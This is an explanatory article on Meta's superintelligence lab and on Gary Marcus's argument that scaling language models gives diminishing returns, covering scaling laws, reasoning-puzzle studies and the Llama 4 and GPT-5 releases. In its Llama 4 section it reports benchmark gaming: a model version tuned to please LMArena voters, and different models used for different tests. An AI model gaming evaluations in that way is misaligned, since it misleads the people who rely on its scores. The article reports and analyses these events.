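# Gary Marcus and other critics who call corporate superintelligence labs hype

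## Meta's superintelligence lab, Gary Marcus and the terms of the dispute

Superintelligence usually means an artificial intelligence (AI) that exceeds humans in all or nearly all intellectual domains. Since 2024 several companies have made building one their stated goal. Meta joined them in June 2025, when its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, founded a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL). A number of researchers and commentators call these efforts hype, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is perhaps the best known of them. Their complaints are that the method behind current chatbots gives diminishing returns as the models grow, and that companies talk of superintelligence to attract investors and staff.

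### How Meta founded its lab

Meta had run an AI research lab, FAIR, since 2013, under Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks. But when the first reports of a new lab appeared, Fortune (2025) pointed out that FAIR had never claimed to pursue superintelligence. LeCun avoided even the more modest term "artificial general intelligence".

After Meta's Llama 4 models met a lukewarm reception in April 2025, Zuckerberg began asking outsiders for advice. One was Alexandr Wang, chief executive of Scale AI, a company that hires people to label and check the data other firms use to train their models. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026), drawing on a podcast where both men appeared, reports that they spoke for about 44 minutes, by Zuckerberg's recollection, and that two days later Wang sent him a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's position. Wang's main advice was to rely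 on a few very strong researchers and be willing to start over.

On 12 June 2025 Meta announced that it would invest $14.3 billion in Scale. O'Brien (2025) reported in *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion* that the deal gave Meta 49% of Scale, valued the company at over $29 billion, and brought Wang and a small group of colleagues to Meta. The stake carried no voting rights, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). In a statement carried in RTÉ's *Meta poaches 28-year-old Scale AI CEO after taking multibillion dollar stake*, Meta said that the two companies would work more closely on training data and that Wang would join "our superintelligence efforts". It is hard to tell from outside how much of the price was for the data and how much was for Wang.

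Zuckerberg hired Nat Friedman to lead the lab alongside Wang. Friedman is a former chief executive of GitHub, the service where programmers store and share code. He had been investing in AI start-ups with Daniel Gross, who also joined Meta. Meta also made a deal involving their venture firm. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* describes the deal as an acquisition, while Fortune describes it as a reported investment of billions.

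The pay offers drew the most attention. The New York Times' *Meta Is Building a Superintelligence Lab. What Is That?* (2025) reported packages as high as $100 million, citing four people familiar with the effort. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, then said on a podcast that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and more than that in yearly pay. Shibu's *Meta’s Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is ‘Being Dishonest’* (2025) quotes the officer, Andrew Bosworth, telling employees that Altman was wrong to suggest every recruit got such an offer. Lucas Beyer, one of three researchers who had just left OpenAI for Meta, called the claim that they had received such bonuses "fake news". When Wired reported packages of up to $300 million over four years, a Meta spokesperson said that was false too.

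Bosworth's denial was narrower than it sounded, though. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* cites Wired's report that he told staff Meta had offered some new hires $100 million as total compensation, not as a signing bonus. Bloomberg reported a package of $200 million over several years for Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's work on large models. For comparison, Lutz (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg is determined to build an AI superteam*, puts median pay for a research scientist at Meta at around $400,000 a year. Meta seems to have offered nine-figure packages to a handful of people, but not to have made a general practice of nine-figure signing bonuses.

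Zuckerberg announced the division to staff on 30 June in a memo that Fortune obtained and printed in full. "Developing superintelligence is coming into sight," he wrote, and Meta's aim was "personal superintelligence for everyone". MSL would include FAIR, the teams behind Llama, the AI product teams and a new lab meant to reach the frontier "in the next year or so". Wang became Meta's chief AI officer and head of MSL, with Friedman in charge of products and applied research. The memo listed eleven recruits, most of them from OpenAI and Google. It also gave four reasons why Meta was well placed, none of which concerned how to build a superintelligence: a business that could pay for more computing power than smaller labs, experience with products that reach billions of people, a lead in AI glasses, and a company structure that allowed bold moves.

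On 30 July, Meta published a public letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, which critics soon read as marketing. In it, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves", though slowly for now. He said others in the industry wanted to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work, whereas Meta would give each person an assistant that knows them deeply and helps with their own goals, probably through glasses that see and hear what the wearer sees and hears. Huxiu's *Meta首席AI官Alexandr Wang披露Muse内幕* (2026) gives a Chinese translation of an interview in which Wang said that he and Friedman helped write Zuckerberg's memo on personal superintelligence. He said the memo already sketched much of what became Muse, the personal agent that Meta released in September 2026. The language has since grown stronger. The headline of Lichtenberg's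 *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (2026) quotes Wang, who also warned in November 2026 that humanity might lose control.

Meta spent less on salaries than on data centers and equipment. Its capital spending, which covers the whole company and not only MSL, rose from $28 billion in 2023 to $72.2 billion in 2025. Witman gives an expected range of $130 billion to $145 billion for 2026. In the podcast transcript *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), Zuckerberg recalled that at the end of 2025 he was about to write a check for "$100 billion, $200 billion" before anyone had seen the new models, and that he asked Wang whether he was sure it would work. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, privately told Wang several times that a bad model would be very bad financially.

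Other companies have the same stated goal. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 to build a superintelligence and release it only once it had proved safe. Gross was its chief executive before he left for Meta, which had tried and failed to buy the company. Microsoft set up a superintelligence team in 2025, and newer ventures such as Recursive Superintelligence have the word in their names.

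### What the terms mean

Llama, ChatGPT and their main rivals are built around large language models, or LLMs. An LLM is a neural network, a mathematical system that learns skills by finding patterns in data. It learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to answer questions, write and code.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches a capable human across most intellectual tasks, though there is no agreed test for it. Superintelligence is meant to go beyond AGI, but it has no agreed formal definition either, as Goldman (2025) noted in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet* on the day of the memo. Reporters disagreed on how the two terms relate. O'Brien wrote that "superintelligence" was what Meta's rivals called AGI, whereas The New York Times described it as more powerful than AGI and suggested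 that executives had switched to it because AGI was so loosely defined.

This looseness makes it impossible to check a claim that superintelligence is "in sight", because neither Zuckerberg's memo nor his letter gives a threshold for reaching it. The letter describes what people would use a personal superintelligence for, but not how capable it would be.

### What a scaling law predicts

Much of the labs' confidence in larger models goes back to one OpenAI study. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained many language models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), and measured how their error changed with size, data and computing power. This error, called the loss, measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible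 next token (a word or piece of a word). The lower the probability it gave to the token that came next, the higher the loss.

They found that the loss follows a simple formula, a scaling law. If L is the loss and C the computing power spent on training, and if one divides that power sensibly between a bigger model and more data, then

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Because the exponent is small, adding computing power reduces the loss slowly. Ten times the computing power multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), a cut of about 11%, and a hundred times cuts it by about 21%. The second tenfold increase removes slightly less of the original loss than the first, yet requires ten times as much additional computing power. Halving the loss takes about a million times the computing power.

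It is not in dispute that the scaling laws included diminishing returns from the start. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that "there are diminishing returns with increasing scale", and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that each doubling of model size or data lowers the loss by only a few percent. The result attracted the labs because the trend was regular. It held over more than six orders of magnitude, with no sign of bending, so a company could estimate how much a larger model would gain before paying for it.

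The formula did not survive unchanged. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that the earlier work had favored size too heavily. For a tenfold increase in computing power, Kaplan and colleagues had advised a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times more data. The new results called for both to grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2 each. To test this, the researchers trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter the size of its predecessor Gopher, on about four times the data and with the same computing power. Chinchilla did better across a large range of tasks. (Jack Rae, who had led early work on both models, was among the eleven recruits in Zuckerberg's memo.)

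Hoffmann and colleagues also wrote the law in a form with a floor:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers fitted to their results. E is the part of the error that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. Kaplan and colleagues had also expected such a floor. But they said that near the floor, a model's distance from it may be a better measure than the total loss, and even a small reduction in that distance might mean a significant gain in quality.

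The main limit of these laws is that they predict error in guessing text, and Kaplan and colleagues left open whether reducing this error would translate into ability at tasks. Later work gives a mixed answer. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalyzed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), citing a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, reports that this error corresponds to ability as long as the training data stays the same, but companies usually change their data from one model to the next. The laws also do not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. By mid-2025, The New York Times reported, companies had used up nearly all the English text on the internet and were turning to this method.

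Small gains in accuracy can also matter more than they appear to. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) considers a task with many steps, where one mistake ruins the result. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has an even chance at about 693 steps, so a gain of less than one percentage point makes the feasible task ten times longer. The calculation assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the model never repairs its own mistakes, and the paper's own experiments show that accuracy does not stay constant over a long task. Still, it shows that returns can shrink on one measure while growing on another, so a claim of "diminishing returns" needs to specify the measure.

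### Gary Marcus and the two charges

Marcus is a cognitive scientist and an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University. In his early research, he used children's errors such as "goed" and "breaked" to study how the mind handles rules. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he argued that an account of the mind would need explicit symbols as well as neural networks, so his doubts about neural networks on their own are much older than ChatGPT. He founded a machine-learning company, Geometric Intelligence, which Uber bought in 2016, and he briefly ran Uber's AI work. His 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" made him the most visible opponent of the view that scaling alone will lead to AGI. He does not regard AI as harmless or unimportant, and in 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

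The same people often make both the technical charge and the marketing charge. Subbarao Kambhampati, an AI researcher at Arizona State University, told The New York Times in June 2025, "I don't believe we are anywhere near A.G.I. or superintelligence." He also said that the terms had become "a branding thing".

But the technical charge and the marketing charge could each be true without the other. A company could sincerely pursue superintelligence with a method that will not get there. LeCun, while still at Meta, held something close to this view of the industry. O'Brien quotes him saying that LLMs cannot reason, plan or remember except superficially, and that his own team's plan had "always been to reach human intelligence and go beyond it". LLMs could also keep improving for years while executives chose the word "superintelligence" mainly for its effect on recruits and shareholders. The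 technical charge depends on how models performed as companies spent more on them, and on whether the gains came from scale. Judging the marketing charge requires looking at what the companies meant by the word and whether it changed what they built.

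## Marcus's argument that bigger language models will not reach general intelligence

Marcus made his technical argument in a series of essays in 2025. The best known, *The Fever Dream of Imminent ‘Superintelligence’ Is Finally Breaking* (2025), appeared in The New York Times in September, a month after OpenAI released GPT-5. He argues against what he calls pure scaling, the idea that more data and computing power will by themselves turn language models into AGI. If he is right about AGI, superintelligence is even further off.

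### The argument

Marcus first argues that scaling laws are only observed trends. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025), he quotes his own 2022 essay, which compared them to Moore's law, a trend in computer chips that held for decades and then arguably slowed. He also objected that scaling laws measure how well models predict words, not how well they understand them. Few people now dispute his first point. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also described the laws as observed trends in late 2024.

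The next step in Marcus's argument comes from a 1998 experiment, which he describes in *‘Not on the Best Path’*, an interview with Leah Hoffmann. He trained small neural networks to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers as examples. The networks could copy some even numbers they had not seen before, but they failed systematically on odd ones. Even numbers in binary always end in 0, so the networks had never been trained to output a final 1. Marcus concluded that neural networks are good at filling in between their training cases and bad at going beyond them. Researchers now call this problem distribution shift, meaning that the cases a model is used on differ from the ones it was trained on.

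He then argues that current models still fail in this way. They invent facts (known as hallucination), make elementary reasoning errors, and play illegal chess moves despite being trained on huge numbers of games. Marcus attributes much of this to the lack of a proper world model, an internal representation of things and how they behave. Someone reading a novel, for example, keeps track of who the characters are and what they want. Marcus argues that LLMs do not reliably build such a model, and that making them bigger will not change that.

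His alternative is neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols, rules or logic. He wants such systems to reason over world models and to start with some built-in grasp of time, space and causality, as he thinks infants do.

Marcus's argument is weakest where it moves from distribution shift to the conclusion that bigger models will not reach general intelligence. A network that fails outside its training data falls short of general intelligence only if important tasks remain outside that data. The labs have responded by broadening the training so that fewer tasks do, and we can't infer how far that will go from a 1998 experiment on tiny networks. The evidence on world models is also mixed. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026) describes a small model that trained only on lists of Othello moves and still formed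 an internal picture of the board. Another model learned to give almost flawless driving directions for New York, but its internal map was full of impossible routes.

### Apple's puzzles

Marcus relies heavily on two studies from the summer of 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models, which are LLMs trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. They used four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise gradually. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so 5 disks take 31 moves, 8 take 255 and 10 take 1,023. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and a simulator checked every move.

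On easy puzzles, ordinary LLMs did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better at moderate difficulty, but beyond a certain puzzle size the accuracy of both fell to about zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to collapse at 7 or 8 disks. Near that point they also wrote less, although they were well below their output limit. When the researchers put the solution method into the prompt, so that a model only had to carry it out, it still failed at roughly the same size.

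Lawsen (2025) replied the same month in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that Lawsen says Anthropic's model Claude Opus mostly wrote. Lawsen pointed out that Apple had marked models down for failing to solve River Crossing puzzles that have no solution. In these puzzles, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat under certain rules, which is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat for three. On the Tower of Hanoi, Lawsen argued that models were cutting long answers short, and quoted one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that prints the moves, several models handled 15 disks with very high accuracy, though in too few trials for firm figures.

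Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible crossings and the Hanoi puzzles above 12 disks, but stood by their conclusion. They noted that with 8 disks, the first wrong move comes around move 40, long before a model runs out of space.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tried to settle the matter by testing Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time to keep each answer short, but the model still failed at around 8 disks. When they used only River Crossing puzzles that have a solution, however, it handled 100 pairs. It also had little trouble with puzzles with a two-person boat, a kind on which the models Apple tested had collapsed.

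The Tower of Hanoi failure looks real, at least for models of that period working without tools, but it is less clear whether it is a failure of reasoning. Errors compound over a long task. At 99% accuracy per move, a solver finishes 255 moves only about 8% of the time, so a small, steady error rate would also look like a collapse. Apple's team did remove the randomness from one model's output and saw no improvement, but a model can make mistakes without any randomness. On the other hand, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks and fewer than 50 with 12, which a steady error rate would not explain. Still, it would be too strong to say the models had no grasp of the method, since they could write it as a program even though they could not reliably carry it out move by move.

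### The Arizona State experiments

Zhao, Tan and colleagues at Arizona State University tested distribution shift more directly in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025). Chain of thought means the intermediate steps that a model writes out. The team built an artificial environment of letter strings with two operations. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. They trained models from scratch on some combinations of these operations and tested them on others.

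A model got everything right on combinations of operations it had seen in training. It got only 0.01% right when it had seen both operations but never the second one applied twice in a row. It would write the correct intermediate steps and then give a wrong answer. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters.

The paper backs this up with a theorem about the expected error on new cases:

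R_test ≤ R_train + 2BΔ + B√(log(1/δ)/2n)

Here R_train is the error on the training examples, n is the number of those examples, and B is the largest possible error on a single case. Δ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the new cases differ from the training cases. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. It fits the experiments, but it is only an upper limit, so it does not show that the error must grow with Δ.

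In *GPT-5*, a newsletter essay of August 2025, Marcus wrote that the study "fully vindicates" what he had been saying for nearly 30 years, and that it found the old weakness "even in the latest, greatest models". This overstates the finding, because the models the team trained from scratch have between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters. The current version of the paper adds two existing models that the team trained further on its letter puzzles, but the larger has 14 billion parameters, which is still far smaller than frontier models.

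The narrow training data may be a bigger problem than the model's size. A model trained only on two operations on letters has had little chance to learn how operations combine in general, whereas a commercial LLM has been trained on countless examples of people combining rules. The model also learned the new combination quickly when the team trained it further on data that included about 0.015% unseen cases. The study shows that networks can fail badly outside a narrow training set. It is much weaker evidence of how often a model trained on most of the internet meets cases outside its training data, which Zhao and colleagues acknowledge they cannot measure because companies keep that data secret.

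### Three meanings of "diminishing returns"

In Leah Hoffmann's interview, Marcus says that he coined the phrase "diminishing returns" for language-model scaling in 2022, but Kaplan and colleagues had used it in their scaling-law paper two years earlier. In its plainest sense, the phrase refers to the flattening built into the scaling-law formula, which nobody disputes.

The phrase can also mean that models are doing worse than the formula predicts. That would be evidence that scaling had stopped working, but showing it requires comparing a model's measured loss with the predicted loss, which Marcus does not do in these essays. In the New York Times essay, he writes that Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had 100 times as much training as Grok 2 and was only moderately better. It is hard to say whether a moderate improvement is less than the formula predicts.

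Other people mean that the gains are not worth what they cost. That depends on prices and revenue, and it could be true even if every new model's performance matched the scaling curve exactly. Marcus often moves between these meanings. In *Scaling is over, the bubble may be deflating, LLMs still can’t reason* (2025), which he wrote just after the disappointing release of Llama 4, he goes from the limits of model size to Nvidia's share price within a few lines.

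### Whether the labs still rely on pure scaling

Labs today do not rely on scaling alone, although some people did believe in it. In May 2022 Nando de Freitas, then a researcher at Google's DeepMind, wrote, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" As Transformer explains, companies now follow the initial training on text with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as coding and mathematical proofs. This accounts for much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use, although most of a model's knowledge still comes from the text. Companies also let their models run code, search the web and use proof checkers.

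May Marcus count these additions as support? For tools, I think the answer has to be mostly yes.

A code interpreter or a proof checker works with explicit symbols and rules, and a model that depends on one is a hybrid. Marcus also counts AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as neurosymbolic. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, adjusts the same network without adding explicit symbols, and labs scale it up too. In February 2025 Marcus described extra reasoning time as "a new thing to try to scale". He expected it to help with mathematics and code, where companies can check answers in bulk, but not with the open-ended real world.

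If an LLM with a code tool counts as neurosymbolic, Marcus risks treating the same products as evidence both that LLMs have failed and that his alternative has succeeded. His forecast that neurosymbolic AI may eclipse pure scaling by the end of the decade would then already have come true, without anyone building the explicit world models he asked for. His narrower claim, that training on ever more text would not be enough, looks right, and the labs' choices support it, but it does not follow that the labs are taking the wrong approach.

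### Who agrees with him, and about what

After the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2025, Marcus wrote in *“Scale Is All You Need” is dead* that the field was starting to agree with him. Several prominent researchers share his conclusion about scaling, but they tend to reject the alternative he proposes.

Yann LeCun publicly mocked Marcus's 2022 essay, but by early 2025 Fortune was quoting him as saying that "just scaling up LLMs" would not lead to human-level AI. Like Marcus, he wants AI to have world models, but his would be neural networks that learn from video and other sensory data by predicting an abstract summary of what comes next. He has left Meta and launched a company, AMI Labs, to build them.

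Marcus cites a NeurIPS keynote by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, for its serious concerns about the current approach, but the two disagree about what should replace it. Marcus's alternative relies partly on building human knowledge into AI systems. Sutton argues in "The Bitter Lesson" that general methods with a lot of computing power usually beat such attempts. Researchers in his tradition want machines to learn from their own experience instead.

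According to Transformer, Sutskever calls 2020 to 2025 "the age of scaling" and says the field is now back in an age of research, "just with big computers". He is still trying to build superintelligence, but he agrees that scale alone will not be enough. Marcus cites Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, only for the observation that Grok 3 sometimes stumbled on basic math and spelling. This supports the claim that models make silly mistakes but doesn't show whether scaling can remove them. Even Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, thinks there is a roughly 50% chance that AGI still needs one or two big new ideas.

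Marcus and others cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) as evidence of wider opinion, but they quote two figures, 84% and 76%, that come from different questions. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* reports that 84% of respondents think neural networks alone are insufficient for AGI. The Decoder reports that 76% think scaling up current AI approaches is unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Neither question is specifically about LLMs.

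In the survey reported in AAAI (2025), 475 people answered, of whom 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. Among those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought that human-level reasoning would need at least half symbolic methods, a result closer to Marcus's own position. Only a little over half of the respondents chose to answer that part, though, and the survey is from before March 2025, so it predates most of the models now in dispute.

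### His predictions and the Brundage wager

Some of Marcus's predictions can now be checked. He offered to bet Musk a million dollars against the forecast that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. Musk did not respond. *2025 in AI predictions* rates the forecast "mostly false", but notes that it is hard to judge because AI's abilities are uneven. Marcus also expected several companies to end up with similar models and a price war, which fits 2025 fairly well. He admits he was wrong to think that OpenAI would save the name GPT-5 for something remarkable.

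The most useful test of Marcus's argument is his bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They published the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* on 30 December 2024. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it can't. At those odds, Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even on average, but an early forecast on the prediction site Metaculus put his chance at 17%.

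Six of the tasks are to follow a new film, follow a new novel, write short biographies without inventing anything, learn almost any new video game within hours, write legal briefs without made-up cases, and produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code. Three require work at the level of a Pulitzer Prize, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize, with little or no human help. The tenth is to turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. A panel of judges will decide the outcome. The suggested limit for each task is about $1 million in computing and ten person-weeks of work.

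On 2 September 2026, in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026), Marcus put the number of tasks solved at "approximately zero". Results on the tenth task quickly made that count outdated. Mathematicians writing for each other skip steps that seem obvious, but a proof checker accepts only steps that follow from explicit rules. That same month, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to its account, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), dozens of AI agents wrote the proof in 11 days under one researcher. In October the company Axiom Math followed with a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which catalogs the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The human-written proof takes up about 15,000 pages. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of agents,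 directed by Axiom's staff, finished in 24 days and found errors, mostly minor, in the published arguments.

Neither project quite matches the test in the wager, because Marcus and Brundage later clarified that success would mean 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, and each company chose its own target. But they also limited the test to papers that rest on mathematics already in computer-checked libraries, or close to it, which should make them far easier than a 15,000-page proof. One researcher working for 11 days is also well within the limit of ten person-weeks. It would be surprising if AI still couldn't do the task at the end of 2027, and the estimate of "approximately zero" already looks too low.

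In the Apple study, Shojaee and colleagues asked how a model that could not reliably carry out a sequence of steps on its own could be expected to write complex code or coordinate tools. The formal proofs from the two projects partly answer that question. The checker rejects a bad step and the agents try again, so the whole system can be reliable even when the model is not. Marcus can fairly call that combination neurosymbolic, although LLMs wrote the proofs.

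Marcus is still well placed to win the bet. Even with the tenth task done, Brundage would need seven of the other nine, including at least one of the three that require prize-winning work. The November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis with AI may qualify as the scientific discovery, depending on how much human involvement the judges allow.

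## What Llama 4, GPT-5 and later models show about diminishing returns

In 2025, Marcus and other critics drew much of their evidence from two releases that disappointed many people, Meta's Llama 4 in April and OpenAI's GPT-5 in August. But a disappointing model is evidence against scaling only if the company scaled something up and got less from it than expected.

### Llama 4 and its scores

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Maverick and the smaller Scout. It entered an "experimental chat version" of Maverick on LMArena, a site where people compare answers from two models and vote for the one they prefer. That version came second, while the version Meta released came 32nd. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that LMArena published over 2,000 of the comparisons, which showed long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. LMArena said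 Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model to please human voters.

The drop from 2nd to 32nd makes Maverick look worse than it was. Score differences on LMArena are often marginal, and the same ranking put an older Chinese model above some widely used versions of Claude. On an index of seven standard tests run by the company Artificial Analysis, Maverick at first scored 49, behind DeepSeek's V3 at 53 but ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Maverick did much worse on long texts. In a test of how well models follow a complicated story, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 90.6% right at 120,000 tokens, while Maverick got 28.1%. Scout, which Meta had advertised as able to handle 10 million tokens, got 15.6%.

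In *Deep Learning, Deep Scandal*, Marcus called Llama 4 one of the clearest signs that deep learning was "reaching a point of diminishing results". He also repeated a rumor from a Reddit thread that Meta's leaders, unhappy with the results, had tried to cheat by mixing benchmark questions into the training data. He found the rumor plausible but wrote that he could not vouch for it. Ahmad Al-Dahle, then Meta's head of generative AI, denied that Meta had trained on test questions and blamed Llama 4's uneven quality on services that were still setting up the models.

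As he left Meta, LeCun told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* summarizes the interview. LeCun's account fits what LMArena had already found, but it does not confirm the rumor about test questions. He has said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, so he may not have seen it happen. He also said Zuckerberg "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and sidelined the whole generative AI group, which helps explain why Zuckerberg hired outsiders to run the new lab.

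Maverick was not a scaled-up model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Maverick uses 17 billion of its parameters on each token, and Meta trained it on about 22 trillion tokens, so training it took roughly 2 × 10^24 operations. Meta's largest Llama 3 model, from 2024, took more than 15 times as many.

Behemoth, a far larger Llama 4 model that Meta announced but held back, is better evidence for Marcus. According to a note in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, Behemoth took more than three times the computing power of GPT-4 and still did not clearly beat the best models from other companies.

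### GPT-5's launch

Altman set very high expectations for GPT-5. At its launch, he compared GPT-3 to a high school student and GPT-4o to a college student, and said that using GPT-5 was like talking to "a legitimate PhD level expert in anything".

Marcus listed the problems that followed GPT-5's release. Within hours, users were posting basic errors, and programmers on the forum Hacker News had criticized in detail OpenAI's live demonstration of the physics of airflow. GPT-5 still struggled to follow the rules of chess. About 3,000 people petitioned to get an older model back. On the prediction market Polymarket, OpenAI's chance of having the best model at the end of August fell from 75% to 14% in an hour. GPT-5 also did worse than xAI's Grok 4 on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles meant to be new to whoever solves them.

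The petition and the betting market are weak evidence about GPT-5's ability. Roytburg (2025), in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*, reports that the outcry was mainly over GPT-5's personality, which users found colder than GPT-4o's. OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days, and Altman admitted, "I think we totally screwed up some things on the rollout". The faults he acknowledged included broken switching between models, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT*. Roytburg describes one trader as betting on whether Google's Gemini would beat GPT-5 in a popularity contest, which compares OpenAI with a rival rather than with its own earlier models.

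Grok 4 did outscore GPT-5 on the ARC-AGI puzzles, but it cost more per task. It solved about 16% of ARC-AGI-2 at $2 to $4 per task, much more than GPT-5 cost, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*. On the easier ARC-AGI-1, Grok 4 scored about 68%, while GPT-5 scored 65.7% at half the price.

Others shared Marcus's view that GPT-5 was a small step. Peter Wildeford, in *GPT-5: a small step for intelligence, a giant leap for normal people* (2025), wrote that the testers he trusted saw an incremental improvement. One of them, the mathematician Daniel Litt, noticed no improvement in his mathematical work. However, Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* called GPT-5 clearly superior to OpenAI's earlier models at coding and creative writing, and Marcus conceded that GPT-5 was "not a terrible model".

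### What GPT-5 could do

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, uses a measure that depends less on impressions. It times skilled people on over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, this "time horizon" is about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. GPT-5's chance of success varied widely among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

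According to Epoch AI, GPT-4's time horizon was 36 times as long as GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times as long as GPT-4's. The second increase was smaller but took less time, about 29 months compared with 33, so the horizon doubled roughly every six months in both periods.

GPT-5 was in line with the trend, and it probably felt like a small improvement because people compared it with models that were only weeks or months old. OpenAI had released several models stronger than GPT-4 before GPT-5, and Marcus himself compared GPT-5 with "last month's flavor of the month". Someone who had gone straight from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would have noticed a much bigger improvement.

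METR's measure uses self-contained tasks that a program can usually score, but METR found that models do worse on messier work and when people judge the result as a whole. It also found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at different levels. Still, METR reported no sign of the growth slowing. By May 2026 its tasks were too short to measure the newest models, and it warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable.

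### Whether GPT-5 tested scaling at all

OpenAI used to train each whole-numbered GPT with around 100 times as much computing power as the last. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 broke this pattern and very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier in 2025.

The reason is how companies divide computing power between pre-training, the long initial training on text, and post-training, which follows it and includes reinforcement learning. Most LLMs used to get about 100 times more computing power in pre-training than in post-training. From late 2024, the methods behind reasoning models made post-training much more productive. In Epoch's illustration, a company that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could use the new methods to get the same performance with only $20 million of pre-training and the same post-training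 budget. These figures are rough and cover only the final training run. If experiments are included, GPT-5 probably took more computing power to develop than GPT-4.5.

If Epoch is right, OpenAI did not increase training compute another hundredfold for GPT-5, so the model cannot show what such an increase would have achieved. *GPT-5 the Reverse DeepSeek Moment* criticizes people for judging GPT-5 as if it were the result of one.

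GPT-4.5 is better evidence for the critics. OpenAI did scale up its pre-training, and Epoch thinks it was probably an attempt to build a model worthy of the name GPT-5. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch's Josh You says he believes OpenAI found it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model, which was "a big disaster" from OpenAI's perspective. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) puts that year's progress on software tasks on or somewhat above trend, but also says pre-training seemed to be giving weaker returns than before.

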